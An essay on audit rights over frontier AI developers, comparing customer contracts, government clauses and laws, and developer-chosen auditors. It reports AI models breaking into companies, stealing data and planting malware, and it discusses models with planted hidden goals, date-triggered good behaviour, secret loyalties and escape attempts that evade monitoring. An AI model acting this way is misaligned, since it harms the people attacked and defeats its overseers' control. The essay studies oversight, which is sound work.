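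1. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights and the software that runs them, a short code that changes if anybody alters the files.
2. The sealed area computes the fingerprint of whatever it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature using the chip maker's public key.
4. The customer compares the signed fingerprint with the published one.

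This could catch the return to an older release, which API-TAIL missed. But the developer has to build its service this way, and every answer has to come from the sealed area. Otherwise, the developer could attest one machine and answer from another. A matching fingerprint shows only that the model is the one the developer published. The customer can confirm that the same model passed a safety test only if the tester recorded its fingerprint at the time.

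A customer of a closed model therefore cannot do this check properly from outside. A workable clause would let an independent auditor take the customer's saved answers to the developer's premises and score them against the real weights. The auditor could tell the customer whether the answers matched without revealing anything else, much as Pixdene's auditor reports on Paddington's accounts. Scoring would cost more with a frontier model than with the fairly small models Mei and colleagues used, but probably far less than most other parts of a safety audit.

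### Licensors and insurers

Some of a developer's other contract partners fit the royalty model better than customers do. A publisher that licenses its archive for training, for a payment each time a chatbot uses an article, is in almost exactly Pixdene's position, because the developer counts the uses and the publisher receives a total. The publisher would want the familiar protections: its own choice of auditor, access to the usage logs and a threshold above which the developer pays for the audit.

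If the developer pays a flat fee, the publisher has no running total to check. It may instead want to know whether the developer trained only the models that the licence covers, or whether it deleted its copies when the licence ended. To find out, the publisher would need access to training records, which developers guard closely. It would also need a longer look-back period than most royalty contracts allow, because a model trained in one year may remain on sale after a two-year limit has expired. A publisher with a good audit clause would be an effective auditor of its own licence, but it would have no reason or contractual right to examine the developer's safety tests.

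An insurer's interests are closer to the public's than most customers' are, because an insurer that covers a developer's liability to people the model injures has to pay for harm to strangers. It can ask for an inspection before it offers cover, charge more if the results are poor, and ask for another inspection at each renewal. But its financial interest stops at the policy limit. An insurer that has promised at most $50 million loses the same amount from an accident that costs $60 million as from one that costs $6 billion, and accidents on the larger scale are the main reason for auditing frontier developers. An insurer can also refuse to cover AI-related harms, as some already do, and then it has no need to investigate them.

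### Weak customers and absent ones

The argument from leverage is strongest for large banks and weak for almost everyone else. A customer can accept OpenAI's addendum by using the service, without negotiating. Okoro and Radeljić, who studied how the EU's AI rules affect organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, warn that customers outside the EU may be unable to get full information from a vendor because of intellectual property or security concerns, or limited contractual rights. They add that smaller institutions are less likely to have the specialists that compliance guidance assumes. DORA makes an exception for the smallest financial firms, which may agree to let an independent third party appointed by the supplier do the auditing.

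Customers can pool their bargaining power, as they can pool audits, and one customer's audit could in principle protect the others. That would require confidentiality terms that let a customer report a serious safety fault to a regulator and to other affected customers. A developer could reasonably ask for time to fix the fault first.

That would still leave out people who aren't customers. Their interests overlap with those of customers on some subjects, particularly security, since a thief who reaches the model's weights may also reach customers' data. The two groups' interests differ on other subjects. A business may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, and it has no stake in systems the developer uses only internally. A company that buys a model to write advertisements has little reason to pay an auditor to find out whether another user could get the same model to help attack a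 power station.

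## The case for governments

People who have no contract with an AI developer can still elect a government, and a government can pass a law that forces the developer to open its files. It doesn't have to offer the developer anything in return. Evaluators and customers can see those files only if the developer agrees.

Some audits also require classified information that only a state holds. Judging whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon requires knowing how such a weapon works, and the people who know best are not allowed to discuss it with a private auditor such as METR. Officials with security clearances can compare the model's answers with classified research. They can also warn a developer that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal its model's weights. If officials ignore a bad audit result, a legislature can summon them, and voters can remove the politicians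 they work for.

Outsiders with no legal power to inspect developers depend on them to find and report their own failures. In July 2026, after OpenAI announced that its models had hacked another company, Anthropic searched its records and found that its own models had broken into three companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered such incidents if the companies had kept quiet. An auditor with a right to the logs might have missed them too, but would have had a reason to search. Anthropic's customers had little reason to, because the tests were unrelated to the service they were paying for.

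A government can get access by buying a model, asking for access or passing a law. What it can inspect depends heavily on which of these it does.

### Inspecting what the government buys

The American government had audit rights over its suppliers long before it bought any AI. *Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020), the standard clause for negotiated contracts, lets the contracting officer (the official responsible for the contract) audit a supplier's costs whenever the price depends on them. The records open to inspection include accounts, accounting methods and data in any form. If the supplier must submit performance reports, officials may also examine the supporting material to check the data and the procedures that produced it. The supplier must keep its records available until three years after the final payment.

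The term on performance reports could matter a good deal for AI. If a contract required a developer to report each month how often its safeguards had failed, officials could arguably demand the logs behind the report. But the contract would first have to include that reporting duty.

The government buys much of its AI on terms that give it weaker audit rights. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini, according to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Those are commercial products, and the usual clause for commercial purchases gives the right to examine records to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. The supplier must make its records available at its own offices at reasonable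 times, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). According to a 2009 rule reproduced by Wifcon, a website on government contracting, the clause for negotiated contracts extended to subcontractors, but the commercial clause did not. So if an agency buys a chatbot from a company that runs someone else's model, the right to examine records may cover the seller but not the developer.

Agencies can also sign "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The two sides largely negotiate their own audit terms, so a developer that the Pentagon badly wants to work with may not have to concede much.

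All these clauses exist mainly to stop the government from overpaying, so a developer that charged the right price for an unsafe model would pass an audit under them. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a clause drafted in March, was aimed at the models themselves. It let the government run automated tests at any time on an AI system "as deployed and configured for government users". The contractor had to supply the tools for running the tests, and the government could keep its questions and methods secret. Secrecy prevents a developer from training its model to answer the questions, but it also leaves a developer that fails with no way to challenge how the test was graded.

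The March draft also required contractors to hand over documents on request, including descriptions of how the system made decisions and how the company tested for bias. However, the government could ask only for "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a developer could not be in breach for failing to produce a document it had never written.

GSA scaled back the clause after contractors objected strongly. The revised June draft, described in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), explicitly excused contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets. It also required the government to explain its reasons before charging a contractor for the cost of replacing a noncompliant system. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major complaints, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns,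 comments show* (Will, 2026).

GSA issued the clause at the end of September, to take effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend its use of a model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, so a developer could hardly use its standard ban on adversarial testing to block the government's tests.

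The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud give ordinary customers nothing like this, and the audit rights they do include mostly concern personal data. But the new right is only to question a model, and questioning can miss problems. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to uncover it. Only auditors with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. GSA's tests should catch a model that gives officials wrong answers about tax law, but probably would not catch one that a developer, or an intruder, had trained to behave well until a particular date. The tests also do not cover models that a developer keeps for its own staff.

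### Agreements that a developer can leave

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The work largely concerns national security threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute has also worked by agreement. Both institutes have tested models before public release, access that a buyer under the GSA clause doesn't get.

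A developer that withdrew would not break any law. The institute could keep testing whatever the company sold to the public, but it would lose access to unreleased versions and could not ask a court to restore it. Legally, CAISI is in much the same position as METR.

CAISI's political position is stronger. Dillingham and colleagues list some of what a developer needs or fears from the American government. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could bring antitrust cases. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. A company that depends on so many official decisions will hesitate before it shuts CAISI out. It has much less reason to worry about giving access slowly or selectively, because the government is unlikely to retaliate over something as minor as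 a missing log file.

Hatheway accepts that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous, but doubts that they are independent of the industry. CAISI describes itself as the companies' "primary point of contact" in government, which is an odd description for an examiner. Its work also leaves out subjects such as privacy and the reliability of information. An institute without a legal mandate also depends on each administration's interest in it. The present administration reorganised the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, and industry sources told The New York Times that CAISI had been "sidelined".

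### Laws that require an inspection

Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. According to the law firm Cooley, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor who has suitable expertise and none of the conflicts of interest specified in the law. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and reports any material departure from the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and publish a summary and a redacted version.

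The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has complied with the Act. The Act requires the developer to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and describes how the company will stay within them. Since the developer chooses those thresholds, an auditor could confirm that it had followed a weak framework. The state would still learn something from the audit, because a company may announce strict rules and then ignore them when a release is late.

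California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require similar frameworks and incident reports, but Cooley notes that neither requires an audit. Officials in those states can still investigate. In November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for investigations, Crowell & Moring report. An investigator usually needs some sign of trouble before starting, whereas Illinois's annual audit also covers companies that nobody suspects.

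The EU's AI Act gives the power of inspection to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents do not settle whether the model complies, or when the Office is investigating an EU-wide risk. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it may request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. These powers became enforceable in August 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the European rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

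Such evaluations are not routine under the AI Act. Outside testing comes more often through the voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to testing their most capable models themselves and to having qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent testing if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could apply often.

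The most ambitious American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office describes two levels of inspection. A developer that over three years has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development would undergo a yearly audit of its compliance, as in Illinois. One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The verifier could see unredacted records "at any time".

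This verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, which the Illinois auditor mostly does not. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is the right question, though two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the answer if, for example, a model might lead to a new class of medicines but also carried a small chance of an attack that kills thousands. A verifier who thought that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. Developers would also have to report four kinds of safety incident to the government, three of which need not involve any harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

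| Law | Inspection | Who selects the inspector | What reaches the government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit, from 2028 | The developer, within rules on expertise and conflicts | The full report |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | None required | – | Developers' own reports, and whatever an investigation finds |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation when the AI Office decides that it needs one | The AI Office, which can do the work itself | Everything the evaluation finds |
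| FRONTIER Act (proposed), largest developers | Continuous assessment, as well as a yearly audit | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Any finding of imminent catastrophic risk, within 72 hours |

Customers cannot inspect a developer that sells nothing. A law could close that gap completely, but American legislation so far does not. Safe Superintelligence, or any company that trained a powerful model and kept it to itself, could fall below the revenue threshold in Illinois and both thresholds in the federal FRONTIER Act, however much it spent. The federal bill would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. A threshold based on computing power or spending alone would better identify which developers need an audit.

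### Evaluators who stay in the building

An annual audit also suits an industry that changes more slowly than AI. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the American government to place outside evaluators permanently inside the laboratories. A few people from an organisation such as METR would work at OpenAI, where they would read internal messages and logs, ask to speak to executives and contact federal agencies directly. After an incident, the government could send a team to find out what happened. Leicht argues that the worst risks often come from choices a company makes long before release, such as how to set up a training run, and that somebody who arrives once a year to test the finished model will be too late to question those choices.

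Leicht would rather send evaluators than officials. Evaluators have technical skills that the government lacks, and they already know the developers' safety teams, who might stop talking if someone from the National Security Agency joined the conversation. They would also remain useful whichever department ended up in charge of AI. Leicht also thinks that this much access is too intrusive for a government to have directly, and points to the Chinese Communist Party's practice of placing officials in private companies. The evaluators could not give orders. They would report what they saw to the government, which would decide what to do.

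Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to see things as the staff do. Leicht replies that this is a bigger problem now, when developers can choose whether to admit an evaluator at all. METR's experience supports that reply, since METR has acknowledged that needing to stay on good terms with developers made it slower to contest redactions. A government mandate would remove much of that pressure, though evaluators could still become friends with the staff. Rotating the evaluators would help, but Leicht doubts that there are enough of them yet. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, another evaluator called Apollo Research is approaching that point, and the rest are a long way off.

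A more serious difficulty is how the evaluators would gain access to the companies. Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time, so the plan starts with the White House phoning the companies to say it wants evaluators admitted. The companies would probably agree, because OpenAI and Anthropic would not risk their planned IPOs by suing. Formal agreements, contracts and eventually legislation could follow. Leicht admits that the present way of governing by phone call is "not precisely constitutional" and that it exchanges one objectionable concentration of power for another.

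As an emergency measure this would be better than nothing, and after another serious incident it may be the only option. But it would not create an audit right. A president could decline to make the call if a friend ran the company, and if a developer sent the evaluators away, no court could order it to readmit them. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have much of the same access by law, including the right to see records at any time, whether or not anyone in the White House took an interest.

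### When the inspector has other aims

Dillingham and colleagues raise an objection that applies to almost any audit the executive branch controls. Somebody could train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it covertly favours a particular person or organisation. When summarising evidence for officials, such a model might leave out whatever would embarrass that person or organisation. CAISI and the military have good reason to search for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to search for loyalty to the administration they serve.

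A company that hoped for a contract might also bias its model in the government's favour without an order from the president or anyone else. Dillingham and colleagues do not report a case of this. Their evidence that governments pressure technology companies is that the Biden administration pressed social media platforms to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court held that the White House had unconstitutionally coerced the platforms, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether coercion had taken place. The argument about AI therefore rests mostly on incentives. It is still a good one, because the American evaluators with access to classified information all work for the executive branch, which would benefit from the bias.

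Their remedy is a technical team that answers to Congress and has a legal right to test the models that officials use. Until Congress creates one, independent researchers could test the commercial versions, which are often the same models. They could find crude favouritism, but the planted-goal experiment suggests that finding a well-hidden loyalty would require access to the weights and training data. The congressional team would need a right to those as well, and a Congress that the president's party controls might not push very hard for it.

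The FRONTIER Act would place only some limits on the Commerce Department, which would license the verifiers. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry, but the bill summary mentions no similar check on their independence from the department. If the Commerce Secretary responded to a verifier's warning with an emergency order restricting a model, the order would have to give reasons, would expire unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings, and could be challenged in court.

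The GSA clause shows that a government can openly mix verification with politics. An executive order of July 2025 required agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and GSA's March draft listed "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma that a neutral model should not favour. The same draft gave the government the right to test for ideological content with questions it did not have to reveal. An agency could have used that power to catch a slanted model or to punish a company whose model gave unwelcome answers, and outsiders would have struggled to tell which.

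GSA removed the example in June and most of the principles in September, after two rounds of public comment. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, as saying that the final version leaves "less opportunity for political weaponization". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was less reassured, because the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", which nobody has defined. Public consultation made the clause much better, and that is an advantage governments have over private customers, whose contracts the public doesn't see. But contractors still cannot know in advance what would count as failing.

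The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what a buyer may do with a model. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) says the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. It told agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

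Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any developer that updates its models has the same ability.

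The government has a reasonable case that elected officials should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to change the rules halfway through one. Anthropic was also free to turn the business down. These points had little to do with finding out whether Claude was safe, but the GSA draft that followed shows how easily safety testing could become mixed up with control over use. The draft gave the government the right to test a model at any time and a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", and it barred a model from refusing requests because of its maker's policies. Officials could have used their tests to find out whether a model still refused such requests, and suspended it if it did.

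GSA narrowed the licence in June, but lawyers disagreed about whether it had also removed the ban on refusals. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reads the June draft as keeping the ban, while Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA removed it.

A developer that has watched this dispute has reason to be careful about what it tells CAISI. If it admits a fault during a voluntary test, another department that wants something else from it may use the admission against it. The best answer is to separate inspecting from buying. A law could name an inspecting body that buys no models, state what it may inspect and why, and restrict which other agencies can use the findings. American courts would then have a stated purpose to judge a demand for records against, as the English courts had in the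 Paddington and tram cases.

It also helps if more than one government can examine a developer. A developer on bad terms with the White House, or too friendly with it, would still have to give Illinois a yearly audit and might be evaluated by the EU's AI Office. Companies have some reason to complain about having to satisfy several regulators at once, and the FRONTIER Act would address that complaint by stopping states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. If the bill passed in its current form before 2028, Illinois might never receive its first audit, and every legally required safety audit of a frontier developer in the United States would depend on verifiers and rules that a single federal department controls.

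## The case for letting the developer choose its auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor doesn't have to worry that the auditor also wants to buy its models or control its exports. It can decide who has access to its weights and dismiss anyone who is careless with them. Financial audits already work this way. A company hires an accounting firm, opens its books and pays the bill. Investors then rely on the firm's published opinion, though few of them could have demanded to see the books themselves.

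The developer also knows better than any outsider where its risks lie. Its engineers know which safeguard they finished in a hurry and which internal agent has the widest permissions, while a visiting auditor could spend weeks working this out. An auditor on good terms with the company can also start early. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a review of how a safety test works is most valuable while the developer can still change the test. Timing matters because a company might release three models between yearly inspections. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days.

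Proponents argue that a developer has so much to lose from a disaster that it will want the truth about its own safeguards, and that an outsider with the power to demand an audit would mostly add delay and the risk of leaks. But a developer may want to know the truth without wanting to share it. If it knows enough to point an auditor towards a weak safeguard, it also knows enough to steer the auditor away. How much outsiders can rely on such an audit therefore depends on what the developer has promised about the auditor and the report.

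### What the companies signed

The voluntary pact that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) It takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives much of the wording, each company must set up four layers of controls and audits:

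1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as they should, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
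4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

The promise about hacking followed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Meta had disclosed a similar incident.

Because the controls apply during training, the external auditor could examine a model that the public never uses. That goes well beyond the audit clauses that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud offer ordinary customers. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the developer sets that standard. A filter designed to catch half of all requests for help with a chemical weapon would pass if it caught half.

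The signatories also wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they named only the board committee as a reader of the auditor's report. A hospital that buys a model from one of the six has no promise of seeing the report or even a summary.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credits the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord itself allows that turning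 the four layers into law may eventually make sense, which is compatible with Amodei's view.

### Deadlines for hiring, but not for auditing

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a board committee meeting.

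These dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired someone, but they don't specify what that person has to do. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the dates carries no penalty.

| Term | What the companies have agreed | What a company could do and still keep its promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualifications | The auditor or evaluator must be independent and external | Hire a firm that has never tested an AI model |
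| Scope | An assessment of whether controls work as intended | Set undemanding controls and have them checked |
| Finishing date | None | Let the first audit run into 2028 |
| Publication | Reports go to a board committee | Publish nothing, or only the good news |
| Penalties | None | – |

The order of the dates is also awkward, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor would naturally check. A company might well ask the new auditor to help write those standards. This could be useful, but the auditor would later be assessing its own work.

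### When the industry would call someone in

The Frontier Model Forum set out its members' thinking on outside assessment in August 2025, a year before the Accord. It describes three uses for an assessor. The first is to confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, checking whether they measure the right thing, or following the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. For example, a test with questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The second is to try the assessor's own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. The third is to supply expertise the developer lacks and build new tests for its internal use. In that role, the assessor works with the developer's staff more than it checks on them.

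The Forum thinks outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model is near or past a danger threshold, and when a safeguard is new. For a model far below the thresholds, a limited check of the developer's results may be enough. This is a reasonable way to use a small number of experts, but it relies on the developer's own tests to show how close the model is to a threshold. If a faulty test places a dangerous model far below a threshold, the developer will see little need for the outside assessor who might have found the fault.

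The Forum itself reports that rerunning a developer's tests often uncovers subtle but important faults of this kind, such as errors in how staff carried out the test or a hidden bias in the scoring method. Developers could address this by having outsiders check a few randomly chosen models, whatever the internal results were. That would not require giving anyone a right to demand an audit, but the Forum leaves the timing and depth of assessments to each developer.

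The Forum also holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. That is surely right, since an assessor who visits for three weeks can't watch the company for the rest of the year. Someone inside the company has to do that, and other industries have an established way of organising it.

### An auditor on the payroll

An internal audit department examines how its own company manages risk and reports directly to the board, so the executives whose work it examines can't easily suppress its findings. The profession dates from the 1930s, and internal audit is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Gomez and colleagues worked out how a frontier developer might set up such a department. They note that signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice are already expected to assign responsibility for checking how they manage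 the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent.

An audit of an AI developer can work at three levels. A model audit checks whether the model's safeguards hold and whether the tests of its dangerous abilities are sound. An audit of the surrounding systems includes access to the weights, monitoring and incident response. A governance audit covers who may approve a release and whether the board hears about problems.

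Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round safeguards. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but they can mislead. Before its 2017 breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, and an auditor who read only the policies could have given it a good report. But Equifax had also left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

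A developer can employ its internal auditors, outsource the work or combine the two. Employees understand how the company works and can see its most sensitive material without any of it being shared outside. However, outsiders may doubt that employees can judge their own company impartially, and auditors recruited from the safety team may have to check controls they recently helped to design. An outsourced provider looks more independent, but it may also sell the developer advice or software, and the developer has to either share its secrets with the provider or restrict what the provider can examine.

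Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists as needed and can withhold the most sensitive files from them. The arrangement can change as the company grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Most industries audit their riskiest areas about once a year. For AI, Gomez and colleagues would add narrower six-to-eight-week reviews when something unexpected happens. They are cautious about full quarterly audits because each one takes safety staff away from their work.

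This is the strongest argument for leaving audits to the developer. An internal audit department that routinely sampled the logs of safety tests might have found the break-ins by Anthropic's models much sooner than Anthropic did, without any outsider needing to see the logs. But the argument rests on experience in banking and other industries. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that audits or similar checks at frontier developers yet covered company-wide governance.

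The Accord's internal team could grow into a department like this, and its reports would go to the right place. But the companies have not promised to separate it from the people who build the controls, and without that separation it would be more like an ordinary safety team.

### Auditors who want stricter rules

Some of the sharpest critics of the Accord stand to earn money from it. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments, describes how a developer could obtain a flattering report without anyone lying. The developer hires a firm that helped design its controls, and the two agree on a narrow scope. The firm tests what is in scope and reports favourably, and customers take the result as an endorsement of the whole system. The developer might also dispute an unwelcome finding, or press the auditor to narrow the scope after a serious flaw turns up.

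Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, defined criteria, and independent review of their work. Reports would have to state what the assessor had left out. Desai also doubts that one profession can do the job alone, since technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms have more experience testing governance and internal controls. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company hire only one of the two.

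Patrick Sullivan, an executive at A-LIGN, makes a similar plea in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that rules would protect the public and would protect auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't." If any outside firm can satisfy the Accord, one that spends two days reading policies can charge far less than one that spends two months testing safeguards, and clients of both can announce that they have hired an auditor.

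Both writers have a commercial interest in strict entry requirements, since A-LIGN and Schellman sell audits and the requirements could keep out their competitors. The requirements might also keep out a small research group that is better at testing models than at obtaining accreditation. Even so, the scenarios the writers describe would not break the Accord's terms.

Their complaint also shows a weakness in the comparison with financial audits. BusinessWorld's *What boards should demand from AI* observes that a financial auditor's opinion carries weight because a rigorous, well-established framework governs it. A listed company chooses its accounting firm, but it can't skip the audit, write its own accounting standards or withhold the opinion from investors. Investors don't need their own right to inspect the books because the law already gives them most of what they would use it for. Illinois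 has begun to do the same for AI safety by requiring annual audits from 2028. The Accord adopts the company's choice of auditor but not the rest of the system.

### What such an audit can establish, and for whom

Under the Accord, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the board committee reads the report. Nobody outside the company holds a right to the audit. The committee comes closest to holding one, because directors can insist that the company complete the audit and can hold its executives accountable if they obstruct it.

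The audit could be very useful to those directors. Suppose a developer requires staff to review within a day every alert about an AI agent trying to reach the internet. The auditor samples 200 alerts and finds that staff reviewed only 120 of them in time. The directors now know something that the executives may not have known, and they can delay a release until the company has hired more reviewers. If the auditor is also allowed to stage escape attempts, the directors can learn how many set off no alert.

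A customer would learn much less. The customer can give some weight to a good report that the developer publishes, if it names the auditor and describes the scope. A published bad report deserves much more weight, because the developer had every reason to withhold it. Most of the time, though, the customer may see no report at all. If every company had to finish its audit by a certain date, a missing report after that date would be a warning. The Accord sets no such date, so a company that is withholding a terrible report can let people assume that the auditor is still at work.

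People who have no dealings with the developer are in the same position as the customer, except that they can't take their business elsewhere. A government doesn't automatically receive the report either. The companies' promise to the White House to hire auditors did not include sharing the results with the government.

A developer could choose its own auditor and still make the audit much more useful to outsiders. Its sales contracts could promise customers the auditor's full findings by a fixed date, under a duty of confidence, and a statement of what the auditor had not examined. A bank that signed such a contract could sue if the report never came, so it would have an enforceable right of the kind that supporters of self-commissioned audits say nobody needs.

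## How much access an audit needs and what that access puts at risk

The four positions differ first on how much access an auditor should have. The American government's purchasing clause lets officials query a model but not inspect its internals. Independent evaluators increasingly ask to inspect them. Developers reply that each additional person with access to a model's weights raises the risk that they will be leaked or stolen. How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is trying to find, and until recently hardly anyone had measured it.

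### From black box to white box

Computer scientists classify access to a model as black-box, white-box or grey-box. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine and alter everything inside the model. Grey-box access covers anything in between, such as seeing the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), white-box access includes the model's weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. Gradients show how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output. Fine-tuning is extra training that changes how the model behaves.

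Casper and colleagues add two categories. *De facto* white-box access lets an auditor run any procedure on the model's weights but not copy them. "Outside-the-box" access covers material surrounding the model, such as training data, code, documents and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor couldn't learn from the weights alone that the developer had skipped a test because it was behind schedule.

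The terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" are too vague for a contract. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions that a company holds when it runs somebody else's model. Casper and colleagues use the same word for a partial view of the model's internals. They also count fine-tuning as white-box access, while other researchers count most of it as grey-box. A clause that promised "grey-box access" could easily lead to a dispute like Pixdene's, so the parties would do better to list the techniques that the auditor may use.

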